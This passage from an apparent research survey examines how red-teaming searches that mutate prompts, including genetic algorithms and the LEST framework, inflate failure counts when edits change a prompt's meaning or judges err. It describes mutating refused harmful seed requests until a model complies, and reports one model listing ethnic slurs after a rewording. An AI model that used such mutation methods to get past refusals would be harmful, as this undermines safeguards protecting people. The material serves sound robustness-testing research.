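Readers gave 87% of the Kuleshov attack's texts their original label, but rated how well the texts preserved the original meaning at only 2.09. The correct answer to a factual question is more specific than a label, but it can also stay the same when the subject changes completely. For example, "How many moons does Mars have?" and "How many wheels does a bicycle have?" have the same answer.

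The largest set of label ratings comes from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods. Five workers read each of 5,581 attacked texts, without seeing the original, and rated how positive or how toxic it was from 1 to 5. A text with two possible labels counted as keeping its label if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. By this test, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments but only 48% to 52% for the three collections used to test sentiment.

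The attacks preserved between 61% and 74% of labels, and the genetic attacks were not notably better or worse than the others. In one case where the label was not preserved, IGA had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly called the new sentence positive. Asthana and colleagues describe label preservation as a narrow aspect of preserving meaning, so even these figures overstate how often the edits kept the meaning intact.

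TextFooler kept the label in 43% of the short film reviews in TCAB, but in 86% of the reviews that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that TCAB counted a positive or negative review's label as lost if the median rating was exactly 3, whereas the other study made participants choose between positive and negative. Different texts and target models may also have contributed. Dyrmishi and colleagues also had participants label unedited reviews as a baseline, and only 88.8% of those received the expected label. Asthana and colleagues report no such baseline for TCAB, so some of the labels that appear lost may have been doubtful before the attack.

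### Paraphrases written by language models

Recent ratings of model-written paraphrases are much higher. Faghih and colleagues asked five annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either could replace the other without changing the answer. The annotators agreed with the automatic checks in more than 92% of cases on every dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used the same criterion for 1,072 pairs and found a match of 96.9% to 98.0%.

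In both studies, people checked paraphrases that an automatic filter had already accepted. The results suggest that the filter let through few questions whose meaning had changed, but they don't show how many such questions the model wrote or how many good paraphrases the filter rejected. The percentages measure how often people agreed with the filter, not how often they agreed with each other.

Two other studies used different criteria. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each pair, with instructions to reject any paraphrase that added, removed or changed key entities, relations, conditions or the intended answer. Their majority verdicts on 500 pairs broadly agreed with those of language-model judges. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) asked whether an edit left the correct answer unchanged and kept the information needed to find it.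 A language model judged samples of every type of edit. Three experts also judged the types most likely to do damage, such as typing errors and missing small words, with 35 samples for each combination of edit and benchmark.

In *Brittlebench*, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The evidence for any single combination is weaker, because even 35 samples without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. Still, changes in meaning can explain little of the edits' effect. The most harmful word-level edit lowered the accuracy of eight models by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of these failures would probably remain after a check on meaning, unlike most of TextFooler's successful attacks.

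*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Annotators examined 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, which were instructed to make one kind of change at a time. They checked whether each paraphrase followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. Quality was uneven, so the researchers built automatic filters and compared the filters' results with the annotators' judgements.

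| Requested change | Share of accepted paraphrases that people also approved |
|---|---|
| More formal style | 93% |
| Different prepositions | 89% |
| African American English | 83% |
| Synonyms | 67% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 43% |

A paraphrase could fail because it was unnatural or made the wrong kind of change, so these figures don't measure how often the meaning changed. They do confirm that automatic filters accept many language-model paraphrases that people would reject, and that the problem depends heavily on the type of edit.

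Other findings from the classifier studies still need retesting. None of these recent studies compares a question about similarity with one about meaning on the same paraphrases. None of them tightens the limits on an evolutionary search until readers agree with the results and then counts a language model's remaining failures.

### When raters disagree

An average rating can hide disagreement. An average of 3 may mean that every worker was unsure, or that half were certain the meaning was the same and half were certain it was not. In the study by Morris and colleagues, an average of 5.1 of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers for a text. Random answers would have given about 3.8.

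Two annotators can also approve most paraphrases but disagree about which ones are bad. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) had two annotators judge a random sample of model-written paraphrases. One judged that 95% kept the intent, the other 91%, and at least one of them approved 98.5%. So both approved 87.5%, both rejected 1.5%, and they disagreed about the remaining 11%. They agreed in 89% of cases, but with approval rates this high they would agree in about 87% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is so common, but the two annotators clearly had different ideas about which paraphrases were bad. The share of paraphrases that changed the intent ranges from 1.5%, counting only those both annotators rejected, to 12.5%, counting those rejected by at least one.

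Agreement also depends on what raters have to decide. Wahle reports a kappa of 0.80 between two annotators on whether a model had correctly made a requested type of change, but only moderate agreement on which paraphrases people preferred. Chataigner and colleagues saw more disagreement over changes between active and passive voice, where models often altered other words too. A tester can reduce such disagreement by asking whether the correct answer is still the same instead of asking about meaning in general, and can include questions whose meaning has obviously changed to find raters who are not paying attention.

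Even attentive raters who agree can be wrong. A rater who forgets that spacecraft can be satellites would accept the "satellites" version of the Mars question. For specialized questions, raters need to know the subject well enough to notice when an edit changes the answer.

Which variants are rated matters as much as who rates them. The classifier studies rated edits that had caused a classifier to make errors, while the recent studies mostly rated paraphrases regardless of how the target model responded. This difference in sampling may account for part of the gap in ratings, although language models probably do write better paraphrases than word-swapping algorithms. Random samples also contain few failures when failures are rare. If 3% of variants make the target model fail, a random sample of 100 will contain about three failures, too few to estimate how many are genuine. Raters therefore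 need to read the variants that caused failures, preferably mixed with variants that didn't, so that they can't tell which are which.

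## How selecting for failures concentrates changed meaning

Variants that cause failures are more likely than other variants to have changed meaning, because a prompt that no longer asks its original question can easily get a different answer. A single edit may be enough to change the question. Shelar and Desell list recorded parent and child prompts for their editing operators, and in several pairs the edit is harmless.

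| Operator | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | I haven't been vaccinated for MMR, am I at risk for measles now? | I haven't been pollute for MMR, am I at risk for measles now? |
| Antonym | Does Instagram put a lot of restrictions on what people can post? | Does Instagram put a liberty of restrictions on what people can post? |
| Masked-word prediction | How can I use mindfulness meditation to control my thoughts and emotions? | manipulate can I use mindfulness meditation to control my thoughts and emotions? |
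| Change of style | Does Instagram put a lot of restrictions on what people can post? | Does Instagram impose extremely harsh restrictions on what individuals are allowed to share online? |
| Paraphrase | How can I use mindfulness meditation to control my thoughts and emotions? | How do I harness mindfulness meditation techniques to manipulate my internal emotional state effectively? |
| Negation | I just got a speeding ticket, could I lose my license? | Could I not lose my license if I just got a speeding ticket? |

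The list gives only one pair per operator and no scores, so we can't tell from it how common such changes are or whether the search favoured them. But the errors in the pairs differ, so a tester needs different checks to catch them.

### Four kinds of drift

The sentences with "pollute", "liberty" and "manipulate can I" are garbled. Most readers can still work out what the "liberty" question means, but they can't tell what the person has missed in "I haven't been pollute for MMR", so a strange reply to it reveals little about how the model handles questions on measles. Cho and colleagues found a similar case in tests on ordinary language tasks, where an operator for spelling mistakes changed "capital" in a question about Chile to "apitpul", which few people would recognize.

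The paraphrase about meditation mainly changes the tone. "Manipulate" sounds less innocent than "control", but the prompt still asks for roughly the same advice as its parent. In the restyled Instagram question, the change of tone can also change the correct answer, because a person could truthfully answer yes to "a lot of restrictions" and no to "extremely harsh restrictions".

The negated question about the speeding ticket changes the request because it can mean "Is it possible that I will keep my license?" With that reading, "yes" is reassuring, whereas "yes" to the original question is a warning. Another operator, which writes a new prompt after seeing the best ones so far, replaced the meditation question with an entirely different request.

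The remaining kind of drift comes from the judge's errors, and comparing the variant with the original prompt won't reveal it. Suppose a program checks answers to the Mars question by looking for "two" or "2". The wording "How many moons does Mars have? Count them by name" might draw the reply "Phobos, Deimos". The variant kept its meaning and the model made no mistake, but the program records a failure, so the search breeds new prompts from that wording.

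Shelar and Desell base their fitness score only on the reply, so it cannot distinguish any of these cases from a genuine failure. Their proposed improvements for future work include independent safety judgments and repeated sampling of replies.

### LEST: apparent failures checked by hand

Moshood and colleagues had three researchers read every apparent failure to measure how many were genuine. Their testing framework, LEST, starts from developers' claims about the safety of their models. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using 97 seed prompts about self-harm, violence and bias, taken from a published collection of requests that a model should refuse. Both models refused more than 95% of the unedited seeds.

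An apparent failure is a case where a model refuses the seed but at least two of three automated judges rate its response to a variant as compliant. The table lists LEST's seven operators with invented harmless examples, and counts each apparent failure under the last operator applied.

| Operator | Example | Apparent failures | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "the best place for lunch" → "the finest spot for lunch" | 50 | 4 |
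| Insertion of an adjective or adverb | "bake bread" → "quickly bake bread" | 32 | 3 |
| Deletion of an adjective or adverb | "safely store paint" → "store paint" | 33 | 1 |
| First to third person | "Where can I park?" → "Where can a person park?" | 1 | 0 |
| Third to first person | "Where can someone park?" → "Where can I park?" | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | "What is a good way to learn chess?" → "How should I go about learning chess?" | 95 | 8 |
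| Swap of the group mentioned | "sports that women watch" → "sports that men watch" | 100 | 3 |

The synonyms come from counter-fitted word vectors, and the operator does not replace names, numbers, pronouns or negations. The group swaps come from a hand-made dictionary that covers eight attributes, including gender, religion and age.

#### From seeds to variants

LEST puts all 97 seeds in a pool. It repeatedly picks a prompt from the pool at random, applies a randomly chosen operator that fits it, and adds the result to the pool if it passes four checks:

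- A model trained to judge grammar gives it an acceptability score of at least 0.5.
- Its perplexity is at most twice that of its seed.
- Its cosine similarity to its seed is at least 0.80. Group swaps are exempt, because naming another group can lower the similarity even when the intent stays the same.
- Its spelling, compared character by character, is no more than 95% similar to that of its parent or its seed.

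Accepted variants return to the pool, so one prompt can go through several operators in turn. The researchers ran this process five times, for 20 minutes each time.

Sending every result to two commercial models would have been expensive, so they then chose a smaller set under stricter rules. The minimum similarity rose to 0.85, again with the exemption for group swaps. Each variant also had to differ enough in its words from the seed and from every variant of that seed already chosen. They measured this difference by the Jaccard distance:

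distance = 1 − (words that occur in both prompts) / (different words in the two prompts together)

For example, "What is the best place for lunch?" and "What is the finest spot for lunch?" share five words out of nine, so their distance is 4/9, or 0.44. That pair would pass a minimum of 0.40 but not one of 0.60. The researchers tried several minimums:

| Minimum distance | Variants left | Seeds with at least one variant |
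|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11,081 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 1,849 | 87 |
| 0.60 | 205 | 48 |

The researchers chose a setting of 0.40. A stricter one would have given more varied wording but left about half of the seeds untested. The comparison does not include how many variants kept their meaning at each setting, so it doesn't show whether requiring new wording also makes changes in meaning more likely. The researchers considered the most heavily edited prompts first, which probably made the final set more prone to changed meaning than a random draw from the pool. They then removed 13 variants that a safety classifier did not label as harmful, which left 1,836. They did not use the classifier to screen the prompts about bias, because it had mislabeled some of them.

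Like a genetic algorithm, LEST keeps a pool of prompts and mutates them repeatedly, but it isn't one because it has no crossover or fitness score, and the target's replies don't affect which prompts it edits. The researchers select for failure only once, when they set aside the variants that the judges flagged.

#### What the readers found

The judges flagged 312 apparent failures, 126 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 186 for GPT-5.5. The three researchers first decided whether each variant kept the harmful intent of its seed. A majority judged that 88 did (28.2%), 159 did not (51.0%), and 47 were unclear. All three disagreed on the other 18.

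They then read the model's replies to the 135 variants that had kept their intent or were unclear. Only 19 replies really complied with the request, 94 did not, and 22 were unclear or disputed. All 19 answered variants that had clearly kept their intent. These 19 confirmed failures make up 6.1% of the apparent failures. Changed meaning was the more common problem, but judge errors alone would have made the automated count unreliable.

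The confirmed failures still matter. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed some for another group when the wording changed, and it did so again in four repeats. Together, the 19 failures contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals.

The readers also examined 150 variants sampled regardless of whether the judges had flagged them, and 134 (89.3%) kept the intent of their seeds. A tester who checked only this sample might conclude that about nine in ten apparent failures had intact meaning, when the true share was below three in ten. All 150 variants had passed the grammar and perplexity checks, but only 99 met the researchers' standard for being understandable.

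### Why changed prompts look like failures

If an edit turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the model should answer it. The judges then see a refusal for the seed and an answer for the variant, which is the pattern they are meant to detect. An edit that keeps the intent produces this pattern only if the model or a judge makes a mistake. The same happens with factual questions when an edit changes the correct answer.

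LEST's counts allow an estimate of how much more often a changed prompt gets flagged. Among the flagged cases, there were 159 changed variants for every 88 intact ones. In the sample of 150, there were 16 for every 134. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

(159 / 88) / (16 / 134) ≈ 15

so changed variants were about 15 times as likely to get flagged. The models had refused the seed in 3,417 of the pairings of a variant with a model. If the sample represents these well, the judges flagged about 44% of the changed variants and 3% of the intact ones.

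The factor of 15 is approximate because it leaves out the 65 flagged cases without a clear verdict. It would be about 9 if all of them were counted as intact and about 21 if all were counted as changed. The researchers also stratified their sample, drawing set numbers from different groups of prompts, so its share of changed variants may not match that of the whole set.

Differences between topics further complicate the estimate. Prompts about bias produced 209 of the 312 apparent failures, but only five of those were confirmed. Prompts about violence produced 43, of which 13 were confirmed. This may be partly because group swaps were exempt from the similarity check. The missing safety screen probably matters less, since the screen removed only 13 variants from the other two topics.

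#### Good models produce more false alarms

In the tests by Cho and colleagues, about 60% of the violations that people read were genuine, ten times the share in LEST. Like LEST, their tool mutates inputs without an evolutionary search, so selection over many generations can't explain the difference. *LLMORPH*, which describes the tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the editing rule and the task.

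One likely reason for the difference is how often the target models really failed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants have changed meaning, and 40 of those 100 produce false alarms. If the model fails on 20% of the 900 intact variants, that adds 180 genuine failures, and 82% of the apparent failures are real. If it fails on only 1%, that adds nine, and 18% are real. As models improve, variants with changed meaning therefore make up a larger share of the failures a search reports, even if the mutation operators stay the same.

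The tasks and judges also differed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that two different outputs can both be acceptable. In Cho and colleagues' question-answering tests, the similarity score accounted for 31% of the false alarms, although mistakes in editing the input were the most common cause overall.

### Breeding from the flagged prompts

A genetic algorithm repeats the selection that LEST performed once. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a population have changed meaning, and the judge flags 15% of changed prompts and 1% of intact ones. Out of 1,000 prompts, the judge flags 15 of the 100 changed ones and nine of the 900 intact ones. If the algorithm breeds only from flagged prompts, 15 of its 24 parents, or 62.5%, have changed meaning.

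If the children resemble their parents, 62.5% of the prompts in the next generation have changed meaning, up from 10%. Out of 1,000 children, the judge flags about 94 of the 625 with changed meaning and about four of the 375 intact ones. About 96% of the new parents therefore have changed meaning.

In general, if the odds are the number of changed prompts divided by the number of intact ones, then

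odds after n selections = odds at the start × (flag rate if changed / flag rate if intact)ⁿ

For a given starting share of changed prompts, the changed share of the parents depends only on the ratio of the two flag rates. The table shows the parents' changed share for several ratios, with a starting share of 10%.

| Ratio of flag rates | After one selection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
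| 2 | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 15 | 62.5% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 21 | 70% | 98% | 99.9% |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any real search. They assume that:

- a child has changed meaning if and only if its parent does
- the flag rates stay the same from one generation to the next
- every flagged prompt is equally likely to become a parent, and no other prompt can
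- nothing removes changed prompts
- the population is large enough to ignore chance

In a real search, new edits would change the meaning of some intact prompts, which makes the changed share grow faster. Many algorithms also let low-scoring prompts breed occasionally, which slows its growth. Under roulette-wheel selection, the ratio of average scores replaces the ratio of flag rates. If changed prompts score twice as high as intact ones on average, the changed share follows the first row of the table and passes 90% only after seven selections.

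The first figure for a ratio of 15 is close to LEST's own result, in which 64% of the flagged variants with a clear verdict had changed meaning. The ratio comes from those same cases, so the match is not independent confirmation. LEST provides evidence for one round of selection, and the figures for later rounds are only calculated. Testing the prediction would require people to read a sample of prompts from every generation of a real search.

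Selection concentrates judge errors in the same way. If the judge often marks a certain kind of harmless reply as a failure, prompts that draw that reply will have more children than prompts that rarely cause genuine failures. A search could therefore keep the meaning of every seed intact and still end up with a population of prompts whose recorded failures are false alarms.

### Checks during the search

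#### Comparing every child with its seed

Comparing each child with its seed requires one embedding per child and prevents the gradual drift in the earlier three-step example. But LEST compared all its variants except group swaps with their seeds, and half of its apparent failures still had changed meaning.

A stricter check would help, but less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a further check removes 80% of the changed prompts in the illustration and none of the intact ones. The changed share falls from 10% to about 2% before the first selection. The check cannot detect the changed prompts that remain, and their children will probably resemble them closely enough to pass as well. With a ratio of 15, changed prompts then make up 25% of the parents after one selection and 83% after two, so the check delays the problem by about one generation.

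If the check instead caught a fresh 80% of the changed prompts in every generation, each selection would multiply the odds by 3 rather than 15, so the changed share would still grow. To stop the growth without removing any intact prompts, the check would have to catch more than 93% of the changed ones every time. Combining several checks would make this easier, but each added check will also reject some good variants.

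#### Reading some of the parents

People can't read every prompt in a large search, but they can read a sample of the parents and remove any whose meaning has changed. Reading twenty parents in each of 30 generations would mean 600 readings. Removing a changed parent counters the concentration because that parent has no more children. The readings also show how quickly the share of changed parents is growing, so the tester can stop a search with too many of them before running the remaining generations.

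The search has to pause while people read the prompts, and if they read only a sample, they will miss some parents whose meaning has changed. Under the illustration's assumptions, those few can multiply again within two or three generations.

#### Keeping the mutation history

LEST stores the full sequence of operators behind each variant, which takes little disk space. If the program also stores the text after every edit, readers who find a prompt whose meaning has changed can trace it back to the edit that changed it, then check that edit's other descendants first.

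Readers also don't have to read every step to find where a prompt's meaning changed. If a prompt has gone through 30 edits and its original meaning never returned once lost, they can read the middle version, see which half of the history contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. This takes about five readings. Crossover makes the search harder because a child prompt has two parents, so its history branches.

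The history alone does not prove which operator changed a variant's meaning. Moshood and colleagues attribute each variant to the last operator applied, but an earlier edit may have caused the change. For this reason, and because there were only 19 confirmed failures, they do not rank the operators.

### Checks on the reported failures

#### Reading every failure

People need to check every item on the final list. Three readers judged each of the 312 flagged variants and the 135 replies, making 1,341 judgements in total. That is about 71 for each confirmed failure, not counting the time spent discussing disagreements. A tester can reduce the work by checking the intent of each variant first, as the researchers did, and reading the replies only for variants that pass.

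Readers also agreed only moderately on the flagged cases (kappa = 0.557). Reading the flagged cases can't recover failures that the judges never flagged, and it comes too late to improve the search. If 96% of the parents had changed meaning, careful reading would reject most of the list but would not supply the genuine failures that the search might otherwise have found.

#### A judge that took no part in the search

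Running a second judge on the reported failures takes one call per failure and can expose prompts that succeeded only because of a quirk in the first judge. It helps more when the two judges make different mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason for doubt. The study collected 6,642 replies to harmful requests, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled them, and the researchers compared four other judges with the human labels. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but the counts fit its description of the ratings, which become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale.)

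On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to make the same errors. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. The average of the judges' scores didn't clearly match human ratings either, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

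A first judge had already picked out every reply in the study, so easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly absent, and the poor results don't show that judges would do as badly on ordinary replies. For the same reason, the study is a good guide to the kind of replies a second judge has to assess when it checks the output of a search. LEST provides similar evidence, since its apparent failures had already passed a majority vote of three judges.

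The study recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are genuine failures and the errors are independent, five flagged replies have a 71% chance of including at least one. But the prompts in an evolved family are far from independent. If their common ancestor changed the question, all five replies may be false alarms, so it is better to collect replies from different branches of the search.

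A second judge also needs to see the seed, because one that reads only the reply won't notice a changed request.

#### Running the prompts again

Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged variant to its target four more times, making 1,248 extra calls. The judges labelled only about 80% of the new replies as compliant, so some of the original flags probably depended on chance.

But 80% is far above the 6.1% of failures that readers confirmed. Repeating a test doesn't reveal that a prompt's meaning has changed, because a model that correctly answers a harmless question will do so every time. It doesn't reveal a judge's consistent errors either. A stable result shows that the prompt reliably produces the same label, so people still have to check whether the label is right.

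Testing on other models doesn't show whether the prompts' meaning has changed either. Shelar and Desell report that the toxicity scores of the best ToxSearch prompts, which were evolved on one model, fell by about half on most other models. Such a test shows how much a failure depends on the target model, but if the question has changed, the correct answer has changed for every model. A prompt that seems to make five models fail may therefore have exposed a shared weakness or become a different question.

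#### Reporting intact failures separately

Once people have read the failures, publishing the counts for each stage takes no extra work. For LEST, the counts are 312 apparent failures, 88 with intact meaning and 19 that readers confirmed. The unclear cases should be reported separately, because leaving them out would hide how much the result depends on the readers' standards.

It also helps to count the seeds that failed, because an evolutionary search could report hundreds of confirmed failures that all descend from one seed. LEST's 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 model-seed pairs that qualified for the test, or 6.6%.

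A prompt whose request has changed can still be worth keeping if it draws a harmful reply. It can become a new seed, so that later variants are compared with its new request.
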